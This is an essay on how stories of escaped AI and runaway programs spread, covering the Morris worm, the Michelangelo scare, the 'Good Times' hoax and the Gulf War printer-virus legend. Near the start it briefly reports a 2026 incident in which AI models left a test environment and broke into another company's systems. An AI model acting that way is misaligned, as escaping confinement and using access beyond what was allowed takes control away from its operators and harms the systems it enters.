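# Stories of Escaped AI and How They Shape Public and Policy Views of Risk

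## Rumors, legends and threat models

Stories of escaped AI describe computer programs that get out of their makers' control and act on machines where nobody meant them to be. People have told these stories for about half a century in novels, films, hoaxes, half-checked news reports and, more recently, accounts of real incidents. An AI system escapes when it acts on computers outside the environment its operators meant to confine it to. It can do this without copying itself, and its operators may well be able to stop it. Loss of control is a stronger condition, in which the people responsible for a system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Many of the stories treat escape and loss of control as the same event.

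The motif took shape in fiction. In John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), a fugitive programmer releases a "tapeworm" into the data network of a future North America to publish what the government has hidden, and nobody can remove it without destroying the network. The worm only carries out his plan, but the program in Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) develops a will of its own. A student writes it to break into other computers and loses touch with it. Years later, having spread through many mainframes and become conscious, it contacts him. Skynet, the military computer system in *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. The third film (2003) reveals that Skynet is software spread across ordinary computers, with no central computer to switch off.

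### Rumor, legend and folk story

A rumor is an unverified claim about current events that people pass on to make sense of an uncertain situation. In *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, DiFonzo and Bordia (2007) emphasize that a statement is a rumor because the evidence for it is weak, and that it may still be true. In the week after the atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, people traded guesses about what had happened, including that the Allies had used a fine mist of gasoline and, correctly, that the energy came from splitting small particles.

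A legend is a rumor that has settled into a stable story, with a plot and usually a moral, which people retell for years with new names and places. Workers who hear that their factory may close use rumors to work out who will lose a job and when, whereas a legend is about how the world works in general. Scholars disagree about which comes first. DiFonzo and Bordia report that some think long-lived rumors turn into legends, while others think some rumors are old legends with a date and location added.

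"Folk story" is the wider term for any account that spreads mainly by retelling, changes as it spreads, and is at least half-believed without a source that anyone can check. A folk story is not necessarily false. Real events can have folk versions too, including the 2026 incident in which OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

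A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause harm, how, under what conditions, how likely the harm is, and what would stop it. Security engineers write threat models to decide where to focus. An escape story implies answers to the same questions, but nobody has written those answers down or checked them.

### Four ways to get the threat wrong

In an invented incident, a company tests a program on a closed network and tells it to finish a set of tasks. A technician has left a working password for a supplier's server in a shared folder. The program finds the password, uses it to fetch a file, and has access to the server for three hours before the staff notice and cancel the password.

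"The program decided it wanted to be free" misidentifies the actor, because it replaces an instruction with a motive and leaves out the technician. "It taught itself to jump through the electrical wiring" is wrong about the route, and a listener who believes it will worry about wiring instead of the passwords left in folders. "Every program like this breaks out within a week" overstates the likelihood. A company makes the opposite error when it dismisses a repeatable failure as a freak accident. "The only cure is to switch off the internet" is wrong about the remedy, since the staff ended the incident by cancelling a password.

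These errors tend to occur together, because password rules seem pointless against a free-willed program that moves through wiring. But they can also occur separately, as when a retelling describes the actor and the route correctly but gets the likelihood wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### What retelling does

Stories can change as they spread without anyone lying. In the 1940s the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman devised an experiment to observe this. *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1960) reprints their account. Allport and Postman projected a busy picture, such as a battle scene or a subway car, onto a screen. Someone described about twenty details of it to a volunteer who could not see it. That volunteer passed the description to a second, and so on through six or seven people, all told to be as accurate as possible. More than forty groups took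 part, including students, army trainees, hospital patients and police officials.

Allport and Postman gave names to three changes that happen together:

- Leveling is the loss of detail. About 70 percent of the details disappeared within five or six tellings, with the steepest fall at the start.
- Sharpening is the prominence that the surviving details gain. One figure in a picture became four, and a train standing at a platform began to move. The odd word "remonstrating" lasted through a whole chain.
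- Assimilation is the pull of what listeners already expect. A Red Cross truck full of explosives became a truck carrying medical supplies. In more than half of the runs with one picture, a razor moved from a white man's hand to a Black man's.

The rumors they studied got shorter, and most of the exaggeration enlarged something in the original, so they also rejected the common idea that rumors grow as they spread.

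As the invented incident is retold, the folder and the technician drop out first because they are dull. "Broke out" stays, one server becomes several, and "got into" becomes "is in". The story no longer includes a cause, so listeners supply one from what they know about programs that break out, which for many of them is Skynet. On this reading, the route is distorted mostly by leveling, the likelihood by sharpening, and the actor by assimilation, and these distortions make a wrong remedy look sensible.

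Allport and Postman admitted that their laboratory was not much like real life. An audience made the volunteers cautious and roughly halved the number of details they gave. The volunteers could not ask questions, hardly any time passed between tellings, and nobody had a personal stake in the picture. Allport and Postman thought most of these conditions made their chains more accurate than real rumors. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumor in a real setting where people were unsure what was going on. They found no distortion of the rumor, which is hard to reconcile with that view. When the issue was important, people passed the rumor on far more and speculated far more, so new rumors arose alongside the planted one.

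The two findings may be compatible. Allport and Postman's curve flattens once a statement is short, because there is little left to lose, and a rumor that starts out short could survive intact for the same reason. If so, an AI story is most likely to go wrong in the first step or two, when a long technical report becomes a headline. People can then spread the error even if they copy the headline accurately.

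Emotion also affects which stories people choose to repeat. Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001), in *Emotional Selection in Memes*, prepared twelve urban legends in mild, middle and strong versions, according to how disgusting they were. In one legend, a man's soda contains a dead rat. He smells it before drinking in the mild version, drinks the soda in the middle one, and swallows pieces of the rat in the strong one. Forty-two students each read the legends at one strength and rated how willing they would be to pass them on. The strong versions scored about 0.7 of a point higher than the mild ones on a seven-point scale, although the students found them the least plausible. The middle versions scored barely higher than the mild ones. A further study counted how many of ten websites listed each of 76 legends. Each extra disgusting element raised a legend's chance of appearing on one more site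 by about 20 percent.

In Stanford Magazine's *Legendary Subjects*, Heath says legends succeed "because they punch emotional buttons", not because they are true. His data support a weaker claim. When students rated 112 legends, plausibility predicted their willingness to pass a story on at least as well as disgust did. Disgust was also the only emotion the studies tested, and stories of escaped AI are frightening but seldom disgusting. Heath and colleagues support the claim about fear only with examples and a plausible theory.

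*Serial killers, spiders and cybersex* (Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn, 2015) reports that people recalled legends about social interactions more accurately than legends about survival. But when 30 young adults chose which legends to pass on, the type of legend made no significant difference. If the memory result extends to machines, a program with a grudge should be easier to remember than one that is merely dangerous, which would be another reason for people to focus on the wrong actor.

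### Why this motif grips people

Stories of escaped AI may outlast other frightening stories partly because of the kind of hazard they describe. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as newness and controllability, then looked for qualities that rose and fell together. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reports that two factors accounted for most of the variation. A hazard scores high on "dread" when it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly spread. It scores high on "unknown" when it is unobservable, new, poorly understood by science or slow to cause harm. Laypeople's sense of risk and their wish for strict regulation rose above all with dread. Experts' ratings followed expected yearly deaths much more closely.

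Judging from the plots, the escaped program of fiction would score high on both factors, because it is invisible, new, unstoppable and a threat to everyone. Slovic's respondents did not rate such a program; they rated things like nuclear reactors, pesticides and bicycles. A password in a shared folder has none of these qualities. Older hazards show the same mismatch between fear and danger. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a list that Slovic reviewed, contrasts the high fear of West Nile virus in some areas, where it was new and well publicized, with the low fear of chronic particulate air pollution, which scientists considered more dangerous than the public did.

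Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. Of these, 105 chose first position for most of the letters, and the median estimate was two to one in its favor. All five are more common in third position, but it is easier to think of words by their first letter. The heuristic usually works because frequent events are easier to recall. Fiction weakens that link, since a film gives viewers a vivid example of an escape that never happened.

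*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a belief can spread through the public because it is already prominent. Some people adopt it because they have little information themselves and others seem to hold it. Other people repeat it, whatever they think privately, because they would lose approval by doubting it. Each repetition makes the belief easier to call to mind and so more plausible to the next person. For example, a lawmaker who privately doubts an escape story might mention it gravely at a hearing to avoid looking careless. "Availability entrepreneurs", who may be activists, officials or companies, try to start such cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein accept that following others is often reasonable for someone who knows little, and that a campaign can force attention onto a long-neglected problem. Their main examples are cascades that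 they think led to bad regulation, so the article is better evidence that harmful cascades occur than of how often they do.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) extends the analysis to institutions. Scientists, agencies, news media, activist groups and groups of friends all receive signals about a hazard, strengthen some and weaken others, and pass them on. The public response then has its own effects. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anyone through radiation, yet it devastated the utility that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation and wider opposition to nuclear power. Amplification depends on the volume of coverage, open disputes among experts, dramatization and a story's symbols. It also depends on what people think an event foretells. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider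 alarm because everyone understands trains, while a small accident in a poorly understood system suggests that worse is coming. AI is such a system, which helps explain why a three-hour intrusion could become a story about humanity's future.

The same article also describes how signals can fade, listing indoor radon, smoking and driving without seat belts as serious dangers that drew little public concern. Its framework explains such cases better than it predicts them, and Kasperson and colleagues called it "fledgling".

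### The case for lay fear

Many risk researchers reject the idea that the public gets risk wrong and the experts get it right. A technical estimate usually multiplies the probability of a harm by its size, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent small loss count as equal whenever the products match. Kasperson and colleagues argue that people also reasonably care about whether they chose the risk, whether they can influence it, who bears it, and how bad the worst case is. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk that society then distorts.

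Kuran and Sunstein proposed insulating civil servants from mass demands for new rules. In *Fear of Democracy*, a reply to Sunstein's later work, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argue that regulating a risk also means endorsing one contested vision of society over another, and that expert cost-benefit analysis ignores this. They concede that ignoring it may keep a divisive kind of politics out of the law, but they prefer procedures that keep regulation rational while respecting people's different worldviews.

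The objection is stronger for escaped AI because there is no long accident record from which to compute a probability. A person who fears a poorly understood system may be responding sensibly to what experts do not know. How cautious to be under that uncertainty, and how much to give up for safety, are partly questions of value. Someone who gives a likelihood that looks inflated, or proposes a remedy that looks excessive, may therefore be expressing a judgment that no expert has refuted. But values don't bear on who or what acted, or on the route, such as whether the program came in through the wiring or with a password.

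## The first worms and virus scares, 1988 to 1999

In the first famous case of a runaway program, experts worked out within days who had released it and how it spread. On the evening of November 2, 1988, Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help, onto the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers and served mainly researchers. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that researchers at Xerox took the word from the "tapeworm" in Brunner's novel and used it for programs that moved between computers doing useful work. That weekend, the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Seeks Talk With Computer Virus Suspect* reported that, according to his mother, Morris had read the novel in his teens and it had first made him wonder about computer viruses.

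### The Morris worm

The worm had four ways into a machine:

- A debugging option in sendmail, the program that handled mail on many of these computers, let a sender mail in commands that the receiving machine would then run.
- Finger, a directory service, had set aside room for 512 bytes of input. The worm sent 536, and the excess changed what the service did next.
- The worm tried likely passwords, such as the user's name, the name backwards, 432 words from a built-in list and finally the computer's own dictionary.
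- Many computers kept lists of other machines that they would admit without a password, and the worm used those lists.

Once inside a computer, a 99-line program fetched the rest of the worm, which hid traces of its activity and looked for more machines. The worm could infect only Sun 3 and VAX computers running a particular family of the Unix operating system.

The Second Circuit, which upheld Morris's conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991), explained that he wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was. The worm was supposed to spread widely while using too little computing time to be noticed, so each copy checked whether the machine already had one. Morris worried that defenders would fake a "yes", so he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the check would take place, and copies accumulated until machines slowed severely or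 crashed, which exposed the worm. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis by two members of the MIT team that took the worm apart, attributes more of the overload to timing errors. The check often failed when several copies started within seconds of each other, and a copy that the check selected to quit kept trying passwords for a while first.

Morris could not recall the worm. He contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who at 3:34 a.m. posted an anonymous warning with three steps for stopping it. Sudduth ended the message by saying he hoped it was a hoax. The message took more than a day to get through, partly because the network was clogged and partly because frightened staff had switched off mail at their sites. Meanwhile, university programmers worked out their own fixes, and most sites were clean within two days. A jury convicted Morris, and he received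 three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Robert Morris released his 1988 worm deliberately, but he made a mistake in how fast it copied itself. People often remember the release as an accident. Spafford, who had read the decoded program, thought that unlikely because starting the worm took a complicated command and the code had no mechanism to halt its spread.

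### What the Pentagon told reporters

The Department of Defense's *News Briefing by Dr Raymond S Colladay* (1988) is a transcript from November 4, less than two days after the worm's release. Colladay ran DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He called the worm "benign", meaning it filled up memory with junk files but destroyed nothing. He said it had affected several dozen of about 300 installations on the research network, and that experts had already isolated it and distributed a fix.

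The reporters kept returning to nuclear war. They asked whether the worm could have reached NORAD, which watches for missile attacks, or the Strategic Air Command. The answer was "absolutely not," because the classified networks were not connected to the unclassified one. When a reporter asked whether "computer terrorism" should enter the vocabulary, Colladay replied that it was not a bad term.

Most of the briefing was accurate. GAO (1989), the auditing office of the US Congress, confirmed that the worm had not altered files or reached classified systems. Colladay knew of no spread abroad, but GAO reported several infected sites overseas. He also described only the mail flaw, although programmers at Berkeley and MIT had understood the finger attack since the day before. "Benign" was a fair description of this worm, but computer experts told GAO that a few changes to the program could have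 made it erase files or quietly alter them for weeks.

At MIT, ten television crews and about twenty-five reporters came to a press conference the same day. Eichin and Rochlis found most of them honest and curious, though disappointed that the worm did nothing visible. A few seemed upset that World War III was not about to start. Mike Muuss of the Army's ballistics laboratory later said he had dreaded a tabloid headline reading "Computer Virus Escapes to Humans, 96 Killed". The experts made comparisons to fiction too. At 4:22 that morning, Rochlis said it felt like the movie *Aliens* as he watched a captured copy try to infect another machine.

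A week later some of the press wrongly believed that a second outbreak had brought down the network. The rumor seems to have grown after people began passing around partly decoded copies of the worm's program. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) says that experts who met on November 8 recommended having one government office handle the press. They feared "circular reporting", in which outlets confirm an error by repeating each other, because so many sites were talking to so many reporters.

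### Six thousand machines

The best-known figure for the worm's reach, 6,000 computers or a tenth of the internet, was extrapolated from a guess about MIT. Late on Thursday, November 3, two MIT officials told a Boston television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers, a number from an engineer's presentation the month before, and that perhaps 10 percent of MIT's own 2,000 were infected. Eichin and Rochlis, who were close to the source of the figure, called the 10 percent "a pure guess". Some reporters explained how these numbers could lead to 6,000 for the whole network, but many others simply announced that at least 6,000 machines had been hit.

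*The Submarine* (Graham, 2005), an essay about how public relations firms shape the news, gives nearly the same account. Paul Graham, a programmer and friend of Morris who was at Harvard in 1988, writes that he was there when the figure was "cooked up". In his version, somebody guessed both the 60,000 and the 10 percent, and applied the percentage to the whole network from the start. The two accounts differ on those details but agree that nobody had counted anything. Graham adds that a later count was impossible because people got rid of the worm by restarting their machines, which destroyed the traces.

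MIT was a poor sample in any case. At one center of SRI, a research institute in California, staff shut down more than 120 machines and found between a third and a half of them infected. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attempts in twelve hours against machines that were not vulnerable. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network told GAO that the total was more likely between 1,000 and 3,000, and Spafford put it at under 5 percent of machines, which also means fewer than 3,000. These are estimates too, and they look too small if someone at Stanford was right to report that the worm had reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. The true number could even be 6,000, but that figure is an estimate that is easily mistaken for a measurement.

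GAO's auditors explained in their report that the 6,000 figure came from the press and rested on MIT's guess. Yet the short summary of the same report, GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), gives "up to 6,000 computers" as one of the office's findings. This is the leveling that Allport and Postman observed, occurring within a single institution. On the worm's thirty-seventh anniversary, Toohey (2025), in *The Morris worm infected 10% of the Internet in 1988*, repeated both numbers as fact and added that Morris had only wanted to count the computers on the network, a gentler motive than the one in the court's ruling.

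### The father at the National Security Agency

The culprit was the son of an employee of the National Computer Security Center, though the claim sounded like a film plot. The center belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying for the United States. A memo attached to the Pentagon transcript informed the defense secretary that *The New York Times* was about to report the family connection, which the Pentagon had not confirmed. John Markoff, the reporter, told Spafford that evening that he had at least two independent sources, and the newspaper ran the story the next morning. By November 6 the *Los Angeles Times* was describing the elder Robert Morris as the NSA's chief scientist in charge of computer security.

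Other reports were less reliable. At MIT's press conference, a reporter cited Pentagon sources who believed the culprit was a student at MIT or Boston University. On Spafford's mailing list, a message sent in the middle of the night misnamed the culprit "Robert Morse". More than thirty years later, *Nervous System*, a history column from the consulting firm BRG, placed the discovery of his father's NSA job "much later" than the worm, although newspapers had reported it within four days.

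A listener in 1988 could not have told the true rumor from the false ones by how plausible it sounded. The true one differed because Markoff had two sources for it. Neither the court's account nor the technical analyses support the idea that the agency was involved in the worm, though the family connection may suggest it.

### Michelangelo

In early 1992, weeks after carrying a story about an American virus hidden in a printer bound for Iraq, news media turned to Michelangelo, a real virus that spread on floppy disks. If someone switched on an infected PC on March 6, the artist's birthday, the virus destroyed data on its hard disk. *Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992), a day-by-day timeline by a harsh critic of the coverage, lists a computer maker that had shipped up to 500 infected machines, a software company that had sent out about 900 infected disks, and Intel, which had to stop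 shipping a network program.

People disagreed about how many computers Michelangelo had infected. In late January John McAfee, who ran a leading antivirus company, told the news agency UPI that the virus accounted for 14 percent of infection reports from about 6,000 sites in the previous year. On February 11 Reuters carried his estimate of five million infected computers worldwide, and a product manager at a rival company repeated the figure ten days later. By March 2 McAfee was telling television viewers that "over a million" systems were infected, while the Associated Press reported that the virus lay dormant in an estimated five million. Klaus Brunnstein, a German expert, gave even higher estimates of 15 percent of PCs in Germany and a quarter of those in the United States.

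In *The Little Virus That Didn't*, a critique of the press written a few weeks afterwards, Smith asked McAfee about the five million figure. McAfee said he had given reporters a range of "50,000 to 5 million, take your pick". He based his projection on a study that had found the virus on 15 percent of computers at 600 sites. The United States had more than 35 million computers, according to Smith, and 15 percent of 35 million is a little over five million. The forecast may therefore have been calculated in the same way as the worm's 6,000, by assuming that the rate at a few places held everywhere. Charles Rutstein of the National Computer Security Association said he had told reporters early on to expect no more than 10,000.

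Michelangelo did little damage on March 6. USA Today and the Associated Press could find only a few thousand affected computers worldwide, and that count was too high. It included 2,400 at a New Jersey college where only 400 machines had any virus, and few of those had Michelangelo. AT&T lost data on two of its roughly 250,000 PCs. McAfee's new estimate was 10,000, based on about 500 calls from victims, which he assumed made up 5 percent of the total.

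Antivirus companies were the most visible beneficiaries. Symantec bought a full-page advertisement and gave away a program that removed only this virus, and a software chain sold a special "Michelangelo Edition" of an antivirus package for $4.99. Trend Micro's *The Michelangelo Virus 25 Years Later*, itself a vendor's account, describes ordinary users buying antivirus software en masse. McAfee's company expected more than $20 million in revenue that year, which many articles left out. McAfee denied seeking publicity and said the scare had cost him money in the short term, because people who had never paid for his software flooded him with calls. That may be true. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who start cascades on purpose, and a consultant named Martin Tibor fits that description better than McAfee does. Tibor telephoned the media repeatedly, admitted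 that he was partly hoping for business, and got one client.

### Did the scare prevent the damage?

McAfee thought the press deserved a medal. A USA Today reporter claimed that "everyone's PC would have crashed" without the coverage, and California's computer information manager also credited the hype. This argument is worth considering because there can be little damage after either a successful warning or a needless one. Symantec reported that more than 250,000 people had obtained its free program, and some of them surely found the virus and removed it.

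But prevention can't explain why the forecast was so far off. If five million machines had the virus in February and it struck only 10,000 in March, owners must have cleaned 99.8 percent of them in a few weeks, including owners who never read the news. Even if every user of Symantec's program had been infected, they would have made up only a twentieth of the five million. Prevention also doesn't explain why McAfee was receiving only about 120 reports of infection a day at the height of the panic, when people everywhere were checking for it. Trend Micro notes that later research found other viruses far more often than this one. The coverage probably saved some people's data, perhaps thousands of people's, but the virus was probably never nearly as common as the headlines suggested.

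The coverage also did harm. Several news stories wrongly claimed that Michelangelo spread through computer bulletin boards, the online message boards of the time. A columnist and a morning television show advised people to leave their computers running from March 5 to March 7, a precaution that would have failed in any power cut. Ross Greenberg, who wrote a competing antivirus program, complained that reporters were not interested in his advice to make a backup and type one command. When a power failure shut down 1,200 cash machines in New York on March 6, customers blamed the virus. Smith worried that embarrassed journalists would ignore more dangerous viruses later, a cry-wolf effect that researchers have since studied with other hazards.

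### Warnings that copied themselves

In October 1988, a month before the Morris worm, a message titled "Really Nasty Virus" appeared on bulletin boards, describing a virus that, unlike Michelangelo, did not exist. Its author signed himself Mike RoChenle, a pun on Micro Channel, an IBM hardware design. He reported that a virus had wiped his disks, and he suspected that it spread through a hidden "subcarrier" in the signal of 2400-baud modems, the faster of the modems people then used to connect computers by telephone. He advised readers to stick to 1200 baud.

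No such virus existed. A virus is a program that does nothing until a computer runs it, and a modem only turns tones into data. Yet the message kept spreading because, as BRG points out, believers passed it on to protect others and skeptics passed it on to warn others against believing it. When someone signing as "Robert Morris III" posted a parody on November 21, advising readers to avoid electricity, batteries and "fire, clothing or the wheel", people circulated that as well. BRG credits the parody to the worm's author, but the signature is weak evidence because newspapers knew him as Robert T. Morris Jr., and he was then under FBI investigation.

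The "Good Times" warning of late 1994 worked even better, because it came by email and was about email. In its early form it told people that a virus was going around America Online in messages called "Good Times", that reading one would erase the hard drive, and that they should forward the warning to all their friends. Nobody ever found a virus behind it. The warning itself did what it accused the virus of doing, in a cycle that needed only people:

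1. A user receives the warning from a friend or colleague, so it comes with that person's credibility.
2. Obeying it costs nothing. The user resolves to delete any message called "Good Times", and will therefore never learn that such a message is harmless.
3. The user forwards the warning to everyone in an address book, since a false alarm seems a small price for saving a friend's files.
4. Some recipients now see "Good Times" in a subject line, often because it is the warning. They delete it unread and tell others that they have had a narrow escape.
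5. Those reports look like first-hand evidence, and the next round of forwarding starts with more of it.

In December 1994 CIAC, the US Department of Energy's computer emergency team, declared the warning a hoax and described the narrow escapes. It also knew of a man who, alarmed by a variant of the story, checked his computer for the first time in months, found an old virus and blamed an email for it.

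Unlike the Morris worm, which needed a Sun or a VAX with a particular flaw, "Good Times" could spread through any computer whose user was worried enough to forward it, and no programmer could issue a fix. The spoken rumors in Allport and Postman's experiment shrank as people retold them, but forwarding copied every word of "Good Times", and people added to it. A later version claimed the authority of the Federal Communications Commission and warned that an "nth-complexity infinite binary loop", a meaningless phrase, could damage the computer's processor.

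### How a reassurance expired

Debunkers of "Good Times" explained that reading an email could not infect a computer, because an email was text and a virus had to run as a program. CIAC limited this claim to the viruses known at the time and warned that programs attached to a message could be dangerous, but most users learned a slogan that left out both qualifications.

The broader claim that email cannot carry an infection would already have been wrong in 1988. The Morris worm reached many machines by mail without anyone reading a message, because a flaw in sendmail, the software that delivered mail, let it run a message's contents as commands. The software that displayed mail was still harmless.

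During the 1990s, the distinction between text and programs became less clear. Word processor documents could now contain small programs called macros, and mail software began to display messages as web pages, which could contain scripts. The Melissa virus, which appeared on March 26, 1999, arrived as a Word document attached to an email. When the recipient opened the document and allowed its macro to run, the virus mailed itself to the first fifty entries in the Microsoft Outlook address book. The old reassurance that reading an email could not infect a computer was still strictly true, but most people considered opening a document from a colleague to be reading.

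In November 1999, the BubbleBoy worm showed that an email could infect a computer without an attachment. Its script was part of the message and ran when a user with vulnerable software opened the email in Outlook or previewed it in Outlook Express. It then mailed itself to everyone in the address book. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw in August, and BubbleBoy hardly spread outside the laboratories that received it, but another worm, Kak, soon used the same flaw and spread widely. The 1994 "Good Times" warning was still false, but people who had believed it and then accepted the correction, that reading an email could not infect a computer, were now misinformed.

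In May 2000, GAO's *Information Security* could still assure Congress that ILOVEYOU, a worm that had just spread around the world by email, would not harm anyone who left its attachment unopened. This was correct because it described only that worm. The 1994 slogan covered all mail programs, including those not yet written, and it held only as long as they did nothing with a message except display it.

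## Two claims about the National Security Agency

Programmers could take apart a copy of the Morris worm to learn what it did, but outsiders can't examine an intelligence agency's weapons or classified networks, so they have to rely on what officials choose to tell them. Two stories about the National Security Agency (NSA) spread under those conditions. In 1991 a columnist joked that the agency had beaten Iraq's air defenses with a virus in a printer, and a newsmagazine later reported much the same thing as fact. In 2026 a senator said that an AI model had broken into American classified systems, and ten days later people online were saying that the agency had confirmed a breach.

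### The virus in the printer

On April 1, 1991, a month after the Gulf War ended, the computer weekly *InfoWorld* ran a column by John Gantz headlined "Meta-Virus Set to Unleash Plague on Windows 3.0 Users". Gantz wrote that he had overheard part of the story at a trade show and got the rest from a friend in the Navy. The NSA had supposedly developed a virus called AF/91, which the CIA smuggled into Iraq through Jordan with a printer. In this account, the virus lay dormant until the bombing began, then knocked out half of the air defense system's computers and printers by eating the windows on their screens, "gobbling them at the edges". Smith (2003) quotes the phrase in *One printer, one virus, one disabled Iraqi air defence*, a short history of the hoax.

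The column used the war to set up a story about an escape. In it, Iraqi pilots fled to Iran with infected printers, an Iranian ministry used the printers, and the virus mutated and spread. The American military, which had mostly settled on Windows, now feared that its own weapon would infect its computers. The NSA supposedly considered every computer with windows doomed, although one that was rarely switched on might last four years, because the virus learned only while the computer was running. The last paragraph explained that the name referred to April Fools' Day, the 91st day of the year.

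Nine months later, U.S. News & World Report told a very similar story as fact, in an article adapted from its forthcoming book on the war. The Associated Press' *U.S. Agents Gave Iraqi Air Defenses a Computer Virus* (1992) summarized it on January 11, two days before the magazine came out. Two unidentified senior officials had told the magazine that American agents in Amman, Jordan, learned that smugglers were about to take a French-made printer to a military site in Baghdad. The agents replaced one of the printer's microchips with one carrying an NSA virus. After that, whenever an Iraqi technician opened a window on the screen, its contents vanished. The officials thought the virus had worked but had probably made no difference, because the allies controlled the air. The Boston Herald's *American Agents Set Virus loose in Iraqi defense computers* (1992) adds that it must have driven the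 Iraqi technicians "to distraction", which was a guess, since the only sources were the two Americans.

CNN and ABC's *Nightline* repeated the story without the escape. The Associated Press summary doesn't mention the virus spreading beyond Baghdad. That same week, Packer (1992) asked about the story in *Virus attack through printer chip?* on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. One respondent remembered from the column that the virus was "slowly wending its way" toward the West. Another said *Nightline* had told exactly the same story except for that part.

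The story was much easier to believe without the escape. By January 1992, anyone with a PC would have had nine months to notice an outbreak among Windows users, but hardly any of the magazine's readers could find out what had happened in an air defense center in Baghdad. Somebody may have cut the escape from the joke on purpose, or the officials may never have heard that part.

The magazine's story also kept the vanishing windows, which are the best evidence that it came from the column. A virus that eats windows is a pun on Microsoft Windows. The magazine reported it seriously as a technical effect on a mainframe, a large central computer that in 1991 usually showed its users plain text rather than windows. Coincidence could explain why both stories included a printer or a route through Jordan, but it is a poor explanation for their sharing both of those details along with the NSA and the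 disappearing windows.

### The magazine's defense

Brian Duffy, the magazine report's main author, stood by it and had "no doubt" that intelligence agents had carried out such an operation, according to Stars and Stripes' *Was Iraqi virus story contaminated* (1992). He admitted that the similarities were troubling, and the magazine was checking with its sources again to find out whether details of the spoof had ended up in its report. Gantz said he had made everything up and knew of no such operation. The book's publisher found the resemblance curious and slightly irritating, and kept to its February publication date.

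Duffy's position had some basis. The officials could have known of a real operation and filled in the details from a story that was going around their offices. The military was interested in such weapons. In *The Manchurian Printer*, a 1995 article about hardware with hidden flaws, Garfinkel quotes a computer scientist who said that an Army center in Virginia had already invited companies to develop viruses for the battlefield. But no evidence for the Iraqi operation has turned up since. A second official adds little if both heard the story from the same colleague, and readers could not check whether they had. John Markoff also relied on unnamed sources when he identified the father of the Morris worm's author, but other newspapers could check the man's name and job within days.

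The engineers who answered Packer mostly argued about whether the attack was possible. Several thought it very unlikely, because a printer sends back little more than "ready" or "out of paper" and the computer doesn't run those signals as a program. A Digital Equipment employee pointed out that one of his company's network printers contained a small computer, which a clever programmer could alter to send false messages to other machines. He added that this didn't show the story was true. Someone else remembered a former classmate at a defense contractor who had grinned about the erratic Iraqi anti-aircraft fire, called it his own work and refused to say more. He was now "putting 2 and 2 together", and the refusal looked to him like confirmation.

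Others in the discussion had heard similar stories before. One recalled a French military magazine's claim, from February 1991, that a virus would stop Iraq's French-built Exocet missiles from hitting French ships. Another traced that story to the Falklands War of 1982, when some British newspapers claimed that France had secret radio codes for disabling Exocets. The virus was added later. This supports the view, reported by DiFonzo and Bordia, that some rumors are old legends with a new date and place.

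### Twelve years of retelling

Smith and others found the printer virus story still circulating long after Gantz had disowned it. Tech Monitor treated the supposed attack as the first use of a virus as a weapon of war and worried that it invited hostile states to respond in kind. In *Printers are munitions?*, a 1997 mailing-list exchange, someone asked about a claim that the NSA had hidden radio transmitters in printers to help the allies target Iraqi air defense sites. James Adams wrote in *The Next World War* (1998) that the operation failed because the Air Force bombed the building that held the printers. *Popular Mechanics* repeated the story in 1999.

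In February 2003, as another war against Iraq approached, a retired airman retold the story in a Memphis newspaper, adding that special forces had also dug up a fiber-optic cable and put a virus into it. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2003) complained that same month that the story kept coming back because it had got into official documents on the lessons of the Gulf War. It also reported that U.S. News still stood by its account. By then a writer repeating the story could cite a newsmagazine, a book and, apparently, government documents, although all of them may have relied on the same two officials or on the joke itself.

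The general danger of equipment carrying hidden malicious circuits or programs was real. In 2008, Farber forwarded a message, *Pentagon's 'Kill Switch'*, that compared the printer story to a newer rumor that a hidden switch in commercial chips had blinded Syrian radar before an Israeli air strike. The message also included a report that the Pentagon had given three contractors chips with secretly added malicious circuits to see whether the contractors could find them. In 2010, *InfoWorld* itself reported that security testers were hiding attack programs in printers and other office equipment.

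Also in 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm that came closer to Gantz's full plot than any of the retellings did. It sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant and spread to many thousands of ordinary Windows computers. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have not officially acknowledged it. Researchers could still work out what Stuxnet did because they had copies of it, but nobody has ever produced a copy of the Gulf War virus.

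### What the senator said about Mythos

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave selected organizations early access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could repair their own systems. The NSA was also using Mythos. The public first learned this from a news report that relied on two anonymous government sources, according to CPO Magazine.

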